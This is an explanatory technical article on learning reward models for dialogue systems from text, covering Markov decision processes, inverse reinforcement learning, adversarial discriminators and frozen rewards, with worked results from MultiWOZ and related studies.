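# Learning a dialogue reward from text and freezing it to train a language policy

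## Dialogue as a reinforcement learning problem, and why its reward is learned

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language to answer questions, complete a task such as a booking, or just chat. Developers usually train it first to imitate recorded text. Many then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards. The reward in chess comes from the rules, but no such rules define a good conversation, so researchers often learn the reward from a corpus, a fixed collection of text or recorded conversations. They can then freeze the learned reward, leaving its parameters unchanged while they train the dialogue system with it.

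The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, a survey of the field, give it five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, which is above 0 and at most 1. The policy, written π(a | s), gives every action a probability in every state. A dialogue earns the return

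G = r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …

and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The dialogue system is the one that acts. The user belongs to the environment, so whatever the user may say next is part of P.

### One hotel booking at three grains

The designer chooses what counts as an action. Suppose a traveller asks for a hotel in the centre from Monday, and the system replies, "For how many nights?" The traveller asks for two nights and a cheap room, and the system replies, "The Alder is cheap. Shall I book it?" The traveller agrees, and the system replies, "Booked. Your reference is 4471."

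At the finest level, an action is one word, or strictly one token, which may be only part of a word. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes language models this way. The state is the text so far, the policy is the language model, and the transition adds the chosen word to the text. The transition is therefore deterministic and known in advance. For example, choosing "nights" after "For how many" always produces "For how many nights". The system's three replies take 20 decisions, one for each of their 17 words and one to end each reply. The transition is random only between replies, when the traveller's next message is added to the text.

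*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) instead defines an action as everything the assistant writes before the user speaks again, and the state as the conversation up to the latest user message. The booking now has three decisions. The transition matters much more when actions are whole replies, because the next state depends on how the traveller reacts, and "two nights, and cheap" is only one of many possible answers.

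The coarsest grain is the dialogue act, a coded move with an intent and slots for the details the task needs. In *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) write such a move as inform(domain=hotel, price=expensive). In this notation, the system first requests the number of days. Its next reply combines two acts, informing the traveller of a name and a price and offering a booking. Finally, it informs the traveller that the booking went through. The state is a record of the slots filled so far, and a separate component turns each act into a sentence. The policy has far fewer options than at the other grains, but somebody has to define the acts and slots for every new domain, and small talk has no obvious slots.

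A discount that mildly favors short dialogues when applied per reply can remove most of the final reward's value when applied per word. Gao and colleagues give an example reward of 20 points for a successful task, minus 20 for a failed one and minus 1 for every intermediate turn. With γ = 1, the booking succeeds after two intermediate turns and returns 20 − 2 = 18. With γ = 0.9 per reply, it returns −1 − 0.9 + 16.2 = 14.3. With γ = 0.9 per word, the final 20 points are worth only about 2.7 at the first word, because 19 decisions separate the two.

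### What imitation leaves undone

Next-word prediction is the simplest way to learn a policy from a corpus. Given a prompt x and a person's reply y, the training loss is −log π(y | x), averaged over the corpus. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that minimizing this loss also minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the human distribution of replies and the model's. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. At the optimum, the policy produces each reply exactly as often as people do.

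Training a model to predict the words in a corpus makes it fluent, but frequency is a poor measure of quality. A corpus contains botched bookings as well as good ones, and the loss weights words from both equally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) described a well-known problem with chatbots of that time, which answered "I don't know" to almost anything. The phrase is common in the training text and fits nearly every context, so it scores well as a prediction even though it closes off the conversation.

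Imitation also ignores the consequences of a reply. The loss for "For how many nights?" doesn't depend on whether the traveller ends up with a room. And the model is trained only on contexts that people wrote, while in use it has to continue from its own earlier replies, including its mistakes. How much this mismatch matters for language models is unsettled. Sun and van der Schaar list compounding errors among the main difficulties of learning from a fixed dataset. Zeng and colleagues cite a theoretical result that minimizing the loss exactly keeps its guarantees over long sequences, but they add that neural networks can't reach the exact minimum and that they know of no study of how the remaining error affects the result.

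Zeng and colleagues report, as a common observation, that models trained only on demonstrations perform worse than models trained further with reinforcement learning on a learned reward. They attribute this partly to exploration, since the policy can find good replies that no demonstration contains. Some of the gain may also come from additional data, because the standard procedure learns the reward from people's choices between two replies.

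### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

Reinforcement learning makes consequences count, but one number at the end of a dialogue carries little information about the decisions that led to it. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

where Gₜ is the return from step t onward. Let the booking earn 20 points at the end and nothing before, with γ = 1. Then Gₜ = 20 at every one of the 20 word decisions. The update raises the probability of "For" with the same weight as the probability of "book", and a clumsy word in a successful dialogue gains as much as a well-chosen one. Only an average over many dialogues separates the two, which is why Gao and colleagues warn of the method's high variance.

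The reward is also hard to reach. A policy that starts from nothing almost never completes a booking by chance, and until it does, every dialogue gets an equally low reward. Gao and colleagues describe how older act-level systems dealt with this by first filling the learner's memory with dialogues from a crude rule-based program that sometimes succeeds. In simulated studies, this step proved essential. Language models get a similar head start from imitation.

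With such a start, a single late reward can be enough for short conversations. Suh and colleagues scored their assistant only once, at the end of conversations of at most five exchanges, and still obtained gains that human users noticed. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes UserRL, a system that compares rewards per turn with rewards per conversation and begins with imitation to keep the policy from collapsing early. Rewards per turn are harder to assign because the merit of, say, the second reply in a conversation is a matter of judgment, while a program can check whether a room was booked.

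### A reward written by hand

In 2016 Li and colleagues tried to write that judgment as a formula. Two simulated speakers talked to each other, one producing sentences p₁, p₂, … and the other q₁, q₂, …. The state was the last two turns, pᵢ and qᵢ, and the action a was the whole next utterance. The reward for each utterance was a weighted sum of three terms.

The term for ease of answering penalized utterances that invite a dull response:

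r₁ = −(1/8) Σₛ (1/|s|) log p(s | a)

Here *s* ranges over a hand-made list of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", |*s*| is the length of *s* in words, and *p* is the probability under a sequence-to-sequence model, a network that takes one text as input and generates another. The reward *r*₁ increases as dull replies to *a* become less likely.

The term for information flow penalized speakers for repeating themselves:

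r₂ = −log cos(h(pᵢ), h(pᵢ₊₁))

The vectors h encode two consecutive turns by the same speaker. If the vectors point the same way, their cosine is 1 and the term is 0. The term grows as the turns become less alike.

The term for coherence kept the conversation on its subject:

r₃ = (1/|a|) log p(a | qᵢ, pᵢ) + (1/|qᵢ|) log p′(qᵢ | a)

The first part measures how likely the utterance is given the preceding turns. The second uses a backward model p′ to measure how predictable the preceding turn is from the utterance, which penalizes replies that would fit anywhere. The total reward was r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃.

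Much of this reward was learned from text, although it looks hand-made. The forward and backward models in r₃ were fixed networks that Li and colleagues had trained on OpenSubtitles, a corpus of film subtitles with about 80 million pairs of context and reply, and r₁ also used the forward model. These two terms carried three quarters of the reward's weight, so Li and colleagues mainly designed how to combine the models.

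Human judges compared the new policy with a baseline that Li and colleagues had trained for coherence alone. They preferred the new policy in 72% of whole simulated conversations and the baseline in 12%. For single replies, they preferred the new policy 40% of the time and the baseline 36%, so nearly all of the gain was in how conversations developed. The simulated dialogues also grew longer, from 2.68 turns under pure imitation to 4.48. The increase in length is weaker evidence, because the rule for ending a dialogue used a list of eight dull phrases similar to the one r₁ penalizes.

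Li and colleagues acknowledged that a manually defined reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects" of an ideal conversation, and they would have preferred rewards from people. But asking users for ratings is intrusive and costly, as Gao and colleagues noted two years later. Their survey listed several attempts to learn the reward, including networks that rate a dialogue's success and discriminators, classifiers trained to tell human dialogue from machine dialogue. By 2026, Zeng and colleagues could present reward learning as a standard stage in training language models.

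### Three meanings of "intrinsic reward"

The subtitle models in Li and colleagues' reward were part of the training system, and their scores did not come from a user or a task, so many researchers would call such a reward intrinsic. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the usual distinction, in which an extrinsic reward comes from the environment and an intrinsic reward is one the learner assigns to its own experience. But "intrinsic" covers at least three different practices.

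An exploration bonus, or curiosity reward, gives the policy extra reward for trying unfamiliar things. *Scheduled Curiosity-Deep Dyna-Q* (2024) applies one to act-level dialogue, based on the error in predicting the next dialogue state. *CDE* (2025) rewards a language model for answers to which it assigns low probability, and caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward so that the bonus cannot outweigh it. Such bonuses measure novelty and don't indicate whether a reply is good.

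Another kind of learned reward is tuned to increase a separate return. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) alternated between updating the policy to increase the sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward and updating the intrinsic reward's parameters to increase the extrinsic return alone, with the gradient passing through the policy update. This improved performance on most but not all of the tasks, which were Atari games and simulated robots, so it is not evidence about language. The method also needs a trustworthy extrinsic return, such as a game score, which open conversation lacks.

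The remaining practice is to have a model inside the training system score the policy's output. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) surveys scores that come from the policy itself, such as its confidence in its own answer. These have helped in mathematics, but the policy can collapse when confidence and correctness diverge. Below, "intrinsic reward" means any score from a model inside the training system, including a separate network trained on a corpus. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) gives an intrinsic reward at every turn, on top of the extrinsic reward, with a weight of 9 in its teaching dialogues.

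### The other speaker

A reward scores what the policy does, but the return also depends on the partner. Training is single-agent when the policy is the only learner in the conversation. The partner's answers may be unpredictable, but their distribution for a given state and reply stays the same throughout training. The transition function P is then fixed, and the theory of Markov decision processes applies.

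If both speakers learn, each one's environment changes as the other learns. A question that drew a helpful answer earlier in training may later draw an evasive one, which makes the estimate of the question's value out of date. This applies to Li and colleagues' setup, where the network being trained produced both speakers' sentences. Gao and colleagues recommend a game-theoretic view instead of a single-agent one for negotiations and conversations among several parties.

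A person cannot serve as a fixed conversation partner for millions of turns, so researchers build user simulators, which are programs that play the user. Older simulators worked with dialogue acts. In the agenda-based design that Gao and colleagues describe, the simulator draws a random goal, such as booking a hotel in the centre for two nights, and keeps a stack of pending intentions that it updates after every turn. Other simulators learn the user's side from recorded conversations. The most common kind today is a language model instructed to play a user.

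A stable simulated user can still be unrealistic. To test whether realism matters, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant against different simulators, using the same judges and algorithm, and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing language model won 51% of comparisons against the untrained original, no better than chance, while the copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. The first copy had also earned higher rewards during training, but only with its own simulator. Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the predictability of role-playing models, which are cooperative and tidy and so expose the policy to only a narrow part of what people do.

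*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also reports a gap between simulated and real users. On a 100-point index of human-like behavior, built with 451 participants, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit a simulator's flaws, such as a tendency to agree with the policy's errors. It therefore trains the simulator as well, which makes the environment more lifelike but no longer fixed.

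Realistic simulators and learned rewards both need recorded human dialogue. MultiWOZ, which Budzianowski and colleagues released in 2018, is a standard source for task-oriented systems. It holds 10,438 written conversations between people, covering hotels, restaurants, trains and four other domains. One crowd worker played a tourist and received a goal in installments, such as finding a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi and then booking it for three people and five nights. Another played a clerk with access to a database. The clerk entered the tourist's wishes in a web form, which recorded the state of the dialogue at every turn, and other workers labeled the dialogue acts afterwards. The labels contained many errors, and *Where is the context?* (2020) notes that version 2.1 corrected many of them by hand. None of the labels is a reward, so a reward has to be inferred from what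 the clerks did.

### Many rewards explain the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward under which an agent's observed behavior was the best thing to do. Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they also recognized that many rewards can explain the same behavior. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh sort the causes of this ambiguity into three kinds.

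A constant reward is a trivial solution. If every state has reward c, every policy has the same return, c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal, including the clerk's. No amount of observation can rule this reward out if we assume only that the clerk acts optimally.

Rescaling is a milder cause. Multiplying a reward R by a positive α leads to the same choices as R. Adding a constant c to the reward at each turn does too, but only if c is still added after the conversation ends. If c stops at the last turn, a positive c favors long conversations and a negative c favors short ones.

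In practice, the main cause of ambiguity in a learned reward is that the observed behavior doesn't distinguish between possible rewards. If the clerks in a corpus always establish the traveller's wishes and then book a room, their behavior fits a reward of 20 for the booking, but it also fits a reward of 1 for each wish established and 0 for the booking. These rewards favor different actions when the hotel is full. Under the first, the system should propose another hotel, while under the second it may as well keep asking questions.

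Newer methods narrow the field by assuming that people choose better replies more often, but not always. In the form that Zeng and colleagues use,

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is a default policy and β sets how weakly the reward influences the choice. A constant reward now makes a testable prediction, namely that people write exactly as π₀ does. Some ambiguity survives even so. Any bonus that depends only on the prompt x cancels out when the probabilities are normalized, and doubling both r and β changes nothing.

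According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this ambiguity often matters little to a designer, because a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is good enough for finding an optimal policy. But the two rewards must share optimal policies wherever the learned reward is used. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can watch the agent in several well-chosen environments can remove the third kind of ambiguity. A fixed corpus does not let the observer choose environments. If no hotel in it was ever full, the data cannot separate the two explanations of the clerks' behavior.

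### Learn, freeze, optimize

The procedure has three stages. The designers first fit a reward model r(x, y; φ) to human text, adjusting its parameters φ until it accounts for the text as well as it can. They then freeze φ at the fitted value φ*. Finally they optimize the policy: it talks with a user simulator or answers prompts from a dataset, the reward model scores the words, replies or whole dialogues, and a method such as REINFORCE adjusts the policy's parameters θ to raise

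E[r(x, y; φ*)]

usually minus a penalty for straying too far from a reference model. Zeng and colleagues describe this sequence for rewards learned from people's choices between two replies, but the optimization stage is the same for a reward learned from plain conversations. In either case φ* reflects the text that people had produced before training began, and each update of θ changes the text that the reward model has to score.

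## Training a discriminator on human dialogue, then freezing it

Between 2017 and 2019, before others tried freezing the reward, several groups of dialogue researchers updated the reward model as the policy changed. Their reward model was a discriminator whose output D is the probability that a person produced a given dialogue or step. Its positive examples are human dialogues from the corpus, and its negative examples are the current policy's dialogues. Training alternates between updating the policy to raise D and updating the discriminator on the policy's new dialogues. The researchers borrowed this method, called a generative adversarial network (GAN), from image generation.

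For a state s and an action a, the discriminator maximizes

E_human[log D(s, a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))]

and for a fixed policy the best possible discriminator is

D*(s, a) = p_human(s, a) / (p_human(s, a) + p_policy(s, a))

where the two p's are the frequencies of the pair in human dialogues and in the policy's. Suppose that people in a certain state ask for the number of nights three times as often as the policy does. Then D* is 0.75, and the policy can earn more by asking more often. Once it asks as often as people do, D* is 0.5. If training succeeds completely, D* is 0.5 for every pair, and the reward no longer favors any action over another. A discriminator in that condition would be worthless as a frozen reward, so anyone who wants to freeze one must stop earlier or find different negatives.

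### The first dialogue discriminators

Li, Monroe and colleagues applied the method to open conversation in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017), a year after several of them published the three-term reward described above. The policy was again a sequence-to-sequence network first trained to imitate film subtitles. The discriminator received the two preceding turns and the reply, and its output D for the whole reply was the reward. Each round had five discriminator updates and one policy update.

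With a single score per reply, REINFORCE again assigns every word the same reward. To give each word its own reward, Li, Monroe and colleagues had the policy complete the reply five times from that point and averaged the discriminator's scores for the completions. A 20-word reply therefore needs 100 sampled completions.

Human judges compared the adversarial policy with a system that reranks candidate replies by mutual information, a measure of how closely reply and context depend on each other. They preferred the adversarial policy for 62% of single replies and the other system for 18%. For simulated three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. This was progress over the hand-designed reward of 2016, which had improved conversations but hardly improved single replies.

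The same experiments also showed that passing for human is a poor measure of quality. Li, Monroe and colleagues trained a separate classifier to evaluate the systems. Its error rate was 10% on the best adversarial policy and 37% on replies sampled at random from an ordinary imitation-trained model. Random variation made the sampled replies harder to tell from human text, even though some were irrelevant, incoherent or ungrammatical.

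Peng, Li and colleagues (2017) applied the discriminator to task-oriented dialogue in *Adversarial Advantage Actor-Critic Model for Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning*. They called its output an intrinsic reward and alternated between updating the policy on this reward and on the usual reward for booking a cinema ticket. Success with a simulated user rose from 81.2% to 87.5%. The "expert" dialogues were 50 successful ones from an agent they had trained earlier, so this discriminator learned to recognize a competent program's dialogue.

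Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, used a discriminator's score for each complete restaurant-search dialogue as the only reward. This improved the success rate of an imitation-trained policy by 7.4%, compared with 4.2% for a handcrafted reward that gave a point for each correctly filled slot. The method still required knowing which dialogues had succeeded, because those were the discriminator's positive examples. The policy learned little with 100 or 250 of these examples, and the main experiments used 500.

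### Scoring each word or each turn

The next two methods drew on inverse reinforcement learning. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018), in *Dialogue Generation*, introduced DG-AIRL, which learns a reward for every word. It assumes that people produce a dialogue ζ with probability

p(ζ) = exp(r(ζ)) / Z

where r(ζ) is the sum of its word rewards and Z adds up exp(r) over every possible dialogue. The best-fitting reward makes the human dialogues in the corpus as probable as possible. Nobody can compute Z, because there are far too many possible dialogues, so DG-AIRL estimates it from dialogues that it samples from the current policy q. The reward model minimizes

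L = −E_human[r(ζ)] + log E_q[exp(r(ζ)) / q(ζ)]

The first term pushes up the rewards of human dialogues. The second pushes down the rewards of the policy's dialogues, and most strongly for those whose reward is high relative to how often the policy produces them. The policy in turn maximizes

E_π[r(ζ)] + λH(π)

Here H is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many words, and λ sets its weight. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke added the entropy term because a discriminator's rewards can be sparse and unstable. They warned that without a constraint, the policy can end up giving the same ungrammatical sentence for every input.

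They trained on about 157,000 three-turn dialogues from film scripts and compared DG-AIRL with imitation, the 2017 method, and an intermediate version that had a plain discriminator and the entropy term. In direct comparisons, judges preferred DG-AIRL to the 2017 method by 47% to 28% and to the intermediate version by 36% to 27%; the rest were ties. When judges rated replies one at a time, they found unusable 69% of the replies from imitation, 70% from the 2017 method, and 59% from both DG-AIRL and the intermediate version. By that measure, the entropy term accounted for nearly all of the improvement, the word-level reward added very little, and the 2017 method was no better than imitation. Agreement among the judges was low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences are weak evidence.

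Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, applied similar ideas to dialogue acts in a method known as GDPL. Its reward estimator f scores one state and one system action. It maximizes

J_f = E_human[f(s, a)] − E_π[f(s, a)]

which is simply the gap between the average score of human steps and that of the policy's steps. From turn t onward, the policy maximizes

J_π = E_π[Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ (f(sₖ, aₖ) − log π(aₖ | sₖ))]

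with k running from t to the last turn. The term −log π plays the part of the entropy bonus by paying more for actions that the policy rarely chooses. Unlike D, the score f has no upper or lower limit.

GDPL also splits f into g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state. The g term is the reward for the action itself. When we add up discounted rewards over a dialogue, the h terms cancel except at the first and last states, so h can move credit between turns, for instance by rewarding progress towards a booking before the booking happens.

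On MultiWOZ with an agenda-based simulator, GDPL completed 86.5% of dialogues successfully, compared with 61.2% for Liu and Lane's method and 59.1% for the same policy learner with a handcrafted reward. The learner was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. When Takanobu and colleagues withheld GDPL's rewards until the end of the dialogue and then gave the total, success fell to 76.4%, so rewarding every turn accounted for about 10 of GDPL's 27 points over the handcrafted reward. Crowd workers read 100 pairs of simulated dialogues and judged GDPL more successful than PPO with the handcrafted reward in 59 and less successful in 10.

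With a neural simulator trained on the corpus, success rates fell to 19.7% for GDPL and 18.3% for PPO with the handcrafted reward. Takanobu and colleagues attribute the drop to the simulator, which sometimes responded unreasonably to the system's acts.

### Trouble with alternating training

A co-trained reward can break down within hours. Li, Monroe and colleagues saw their policy's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rise sharply even though the policy had started from a well-trained imitator. They explain that the policy happens to get worse in a few batches, and the discriminator then recognizes nearly everything it writes as machine-generated, so its replies all earn low rewards. The policy can learn from this that its replies are bad, but not which replies would be good, because it almost never samples a good one.

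Their solution was teacher forcing, which here means adding ordinary imitation updates on human replies between the reinforcement updates. DG-AIRL also used it. Teacher forcing stabilizes training but makes the results harder to interpret, because part of the policy's skill comes from continued imitation.

Liu and Lane reported larger swings in performance with the co-trained reward than with a handcrafted one, which they attributed to the policy having "a moving target". They also described a weakness that co-training doesn't remove. As the policy improves, it may find dialogues that are as good as the positive examples but look different. The discriminator scores these low, which discourages the policy from producing more of them. Updating the discriminator supplies new negatives, but the positives still date from before training. Liu and Lane assumed that users would give favorable feedback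 after 10% or 20% of dialogues, added those dialogues to the positives, and obtained higher success.

In *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?* (2023), Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues later trained GDPL for 50 epochs and found that its success rate fell after the tenth. The policy increasingly ended dialogues by telling the user that nothing matched. They interpret this as mode collapse, a common failure of adversarial training in which the generator settles on a few kinds of output.

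### Learning the discriminator before the policy

In *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained the discriminator and the dialogue policy separately. An auxiliary generator, which never becomes the dialogue system, produces state-action pairs as negative examples without holding a conversation. Once the discriminator has learned from these pairs, it can be frozen while the policy trains.

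The experiments used dialogue acts from MultiWOZ and ran in ConvLab, an open-source platform with a rule-based state tracker and an agenda-based user simulator. Each state was a vector of 392 zeros and ones. It recorded the results of the database search, whether a booking was possible, which slots the user had filled or asked about, the user's last act, and how often the user had repeated that act. Each action was one of the 300 most frequent system moves in the human dialogues, and a move could combine several acts.

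The first step is to make the states continuous, because a generator learns through small adjustments to its output and the bits in a binary vector can only flip between 0 and 1. Li, Lee and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder on the human states. Its encoder compresses the 392 bits into a code of 64 real numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the bits from that code. Training balances the reconstruction error against a KL term that pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution. Similar states get nearby codes, and the generator can produce its own codes in the same space.

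The second step does something similar for actions. From random noise, the generator computes a state code and a probability pᵢ for each of the 300 actions. It then has to choose one. Adding independent noise gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution to each log pᵢ and taking the largest sum is an exact way to sample from these probabilities, but taking the largest of 300 numbers gives no usable gradient. The Gumbel-Softmax replaces this choice with

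yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

When the temperature τ is low, y is almost 1 for one action and almost 0 for the others, but still varies smoothly with p. Li, Lee and colleagues set τ to 0.8 and used a variant that selects a single action in the forward pass and uses the smooth y only to compute the gradient. The discriminator's error can then propagate back through the pair to every parameter of the generator. The earlier methods gave the policy only a score, so they had to use policy gradients to estimate the direction of improvement from many samples.

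In the third step the discriminator learns to separate human pairs from three kinds of negative:

- The main kind is the generator's current output.
- Another is a real human state with the wrong action, such as confirming a booking before the traveller has said how many nights. The state is genuine, so the discriminator can detect the error only from the mismatch.
- The last kind comes from a store of 10,000 earlier generator outputs, which keeps old mistakes among the examples after the generator has stopped making them.

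The generator meanwhile trains to raise −log(1 − D) for its pairs, so this stage is still adversarial and can still fail, but it ends before the dialogue policy starts to learn. Negative examples are also essential. When Shimoyama and colleagues fitted GDPL's reward to human pairs alone and then froze it, the policy learned to repeat the same exchange.

Finally, Li, Lee and colleagues discarded the generator, froze the discriminator, and trained the policy on

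r = r_hand + log D(s, a)

Each dialogue was limited to 40 turns. The handcrafted part of the reward, r_hand, was 80 points for success, −40 for failure and −1 for every turn before the end.

### Why freezing admits off-policy learners

The methods with a co-trained reward all used on-policy learners such as REINFORCE and PPO. These learners collect dialogues with the current policy, score them, update the policy, and discard the dialogues. Because they never reuse old scores, the discriminator can change between rounds without making any training data out of date.

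A deep Q-network (DQN) works differently. It learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each turn, it stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state in a buffer. It then draws old turns from the buffer again and again, moving Q(s, a) towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

This is off-policy learning, because most stored turns come from earlier versions of the policy. It makes much better use of each simulated conversation.

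If the discriminator keeps changing, the rewards stored in the replay buffer go out of date. Suppose that early in training the policy rarely asks for the number of nights, and the discriminator gives one such step D = 0.75. The buffer stores log 0.75, or about −0.29. Later the policy asks too often, and the discriminator would now give the same step 0.3, for a reward of about −1.20, but the DQN still learns from the old reward. A programmer could rescore the whole buffer after each discriminator update, but the Q function would still be fitted to the old scores and would need more training to fit the new ones each time. A frozen discriminator always gives the same reward for the same state and action, so stored turns remain usable throughout training.

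### Results on MultiWOZ

Li, Lee and colleagues ran each method with eight random seeds and averaged the results. For the final DQN comparison, they trained each policy for 500,000 frames and tested the version that had done best during training. Some policies had a warm start, in which the buffer at first contained steps from human dialogues that were later phased out.

| Learner | Reward | Success rate | Average turns |
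|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Handcrafted | 0.870 | 14.96 |
| DQN | Handcrafted + log D, plain autoencoder | 0.953 | 12.30 |
| DQN | Handcrafted + log D, variational autoencoder | 0.985 | 11.04 |
| DQN, warm start | Handcrafted | 0.906 | 13.58 |
| DQN, warm start | Handcrafted + log D, variational autoencoder | 0.937 | 12.26 |

Adding the frozen discriminator cut the failure rate of the ordinary DQN from 13% to 1.5%, shortened its dialogues by about four turns, and sped up learning. The warm start helped the policy with the handcrafted reward but hurt the one with the learned reward. Li, Lee and colleagues suggest this harm may occur because early human examples limit exploration. Performance was worse when human examples stayed in the buffer throughout, with success falling to 0.741 under the handcrafted reward.

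The PPO experiments compared frozen and co-trained rewards. All the policies began with imitation learning, which brought them to a success rate of about 33%. Two co-trained baselines, one with a discriminator and one with a reward model like GDPL's, improved fastest for the first 120,000 frames and then leveled off near 81%. PPO reached about 87% with the handcrafted reward alone. Adding the frozen discriminator improved this result, though by less than it did for DQN.

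The last experiment tested transfer to a new kind of task. Normally, each of the 300 actions had its own position in the input vector, so nothing in the input showed that asking for a restaurant's price resembles asking for a hotel's. Here, Li, Lee and colleagues encoded the domain, the type of act and the slot separately. They trained the discriminator on restaurants, attractions and transport, but not hotels, and then used it to help train a policy for hotel dialogues. They chose hotels because that domain has the most slots, including some found in no other domain, such as parking and stars. The policy did better than one trained with only the handcrafted reward and worse than one whose discriminator was trained on every domain. Part of what the discriminator had learned was therefore general, such as which kinds of act suit which stage of a dialogue. However, the policy still depended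 on the handcrafted reward to signal whether it had booked the right hotel.

### How much the learned reward contributed

That reservation applies to all of the DQN and PPO results with a frozen discriminator, because log D was always combined with a handcrafted reward, which supplied the 120-point difference between success and failure. D is a probability, so log D is never positive and acts as a penalty on each turn. The penalty is 0.30 points for an action with D = 0.74 and 4.6 points for one with D = 0.01. Penalties this small relative to 120 points can influence how the policy completes a booking and give it an early signal of which actions are odd, but the policy could hardly have learned from them that a booking was the aim.

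The extra penalty may also explain some of the shorter dialogues, because any added penalty per turn rewards brevity, whether or not it reflects human behavior. Li, Lee and colleagues don't report a run with a constant penalty of the same average size, which would have separated the two effects, or a run with log D alone, which would have shown what the discriminator could do on its own. Still, the plain and variational autoencoders gave different results with the same formula, so the quality of the learned part did matter.

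The comparison with co-training is weaker than 98.5% against 81% suggests, because the higher figure comes from DQN and the lower from PPO, so part of the gap is due to the learning algorithm. Li, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried various settings for the co-trained baselines without success. Those baselines received teacher forcing every several frames, and a policy that received only the teacher forcing did better than either of them, so the adversarial reward made performance worse in this experiment.

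Co-training had worked for Takanobu and colleagues, who got 86.5% from GDPL on the same corpus. Li, Lee and colleagues point out that GDPL had about half as many actions to choose from and could select several at once, which makes it easier to cover everything a user has asked for. Their experiments therefore show that a frozen discriminator can avoid the instability of co-training in a setting where co-training failed, but not that it would beat a well-tuned co-trained reward.

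All the success rates also come from the simulator on which the policies trained. GDPL's success rate fell from 86.5% to 19.7% with a different simulator, so these rates may be a poor guide to how the policies would perform with other users. Li, Lee and colleagues did not test their policies with people. They tested the best version of each policy, which hides any decline late in training, when a frozen reward has had the most time to go out of date.

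The only direct measurement of the frozen discriminator is its average score on human dialogues, about 0.74. Li, Lee and colleagues note that a fully converged discriminator would give 0.5, but this holds only when all the negatives come from a perfect generator. If half came from such a generator and half were pairs that people never produce, the formula for D* would give human pairs 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't by itself show that the generator imitated people poorly and made the discriminator's task too easy. A discriminator that scored everything 0.5 would also be useless as a frozen reward. The 0.74 is compatible with a useful reward, but also with one that detects only crude errors. Distinguishing between them would require checking the discriminator's scores on mistakes that a fairly good policy makes.

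### A co-trained reward for reasoning

The policies of 2017 to 2020 were small networks that mostly chose among coded dialogue acts. Researchers have since returned to adversarial rewards with large language models. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) introduced R-AIRL, which learns a reward from worked solutions to problems and updates it together with the policy. They tested it on mathematics, medicine and general science questions, not on conversation.

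R-AIRL departs from the usual division into human and machine text. Fanconi and colleagues argue that a discriminator with expert solutions on one side and the policy's on the other learns to recognize style. They therefore also count a policy's solution as positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's. The negatives are solutions with a different answer, along with expert solutions that they have corrupted, for example by flipping a plus sign. The discriminator gives each scored token a reward of

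log D − log(1 − D)

which, unlike log D, is positive whenever D exceeds 0.5. It can score only the last token (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval) or every token (dense).

An ablation with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, supports the concern about style. With the plain division into expert and policy text, the trained policy solved 31% of problems. With the answer-agreement rule, it solved 56%, and the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. Corrupted solutions raised the correlation to 0.54. If the expert's answer is right, agreeing with it is the same as being correct, so the method needs something close to an answer key, which most conversation lacks.

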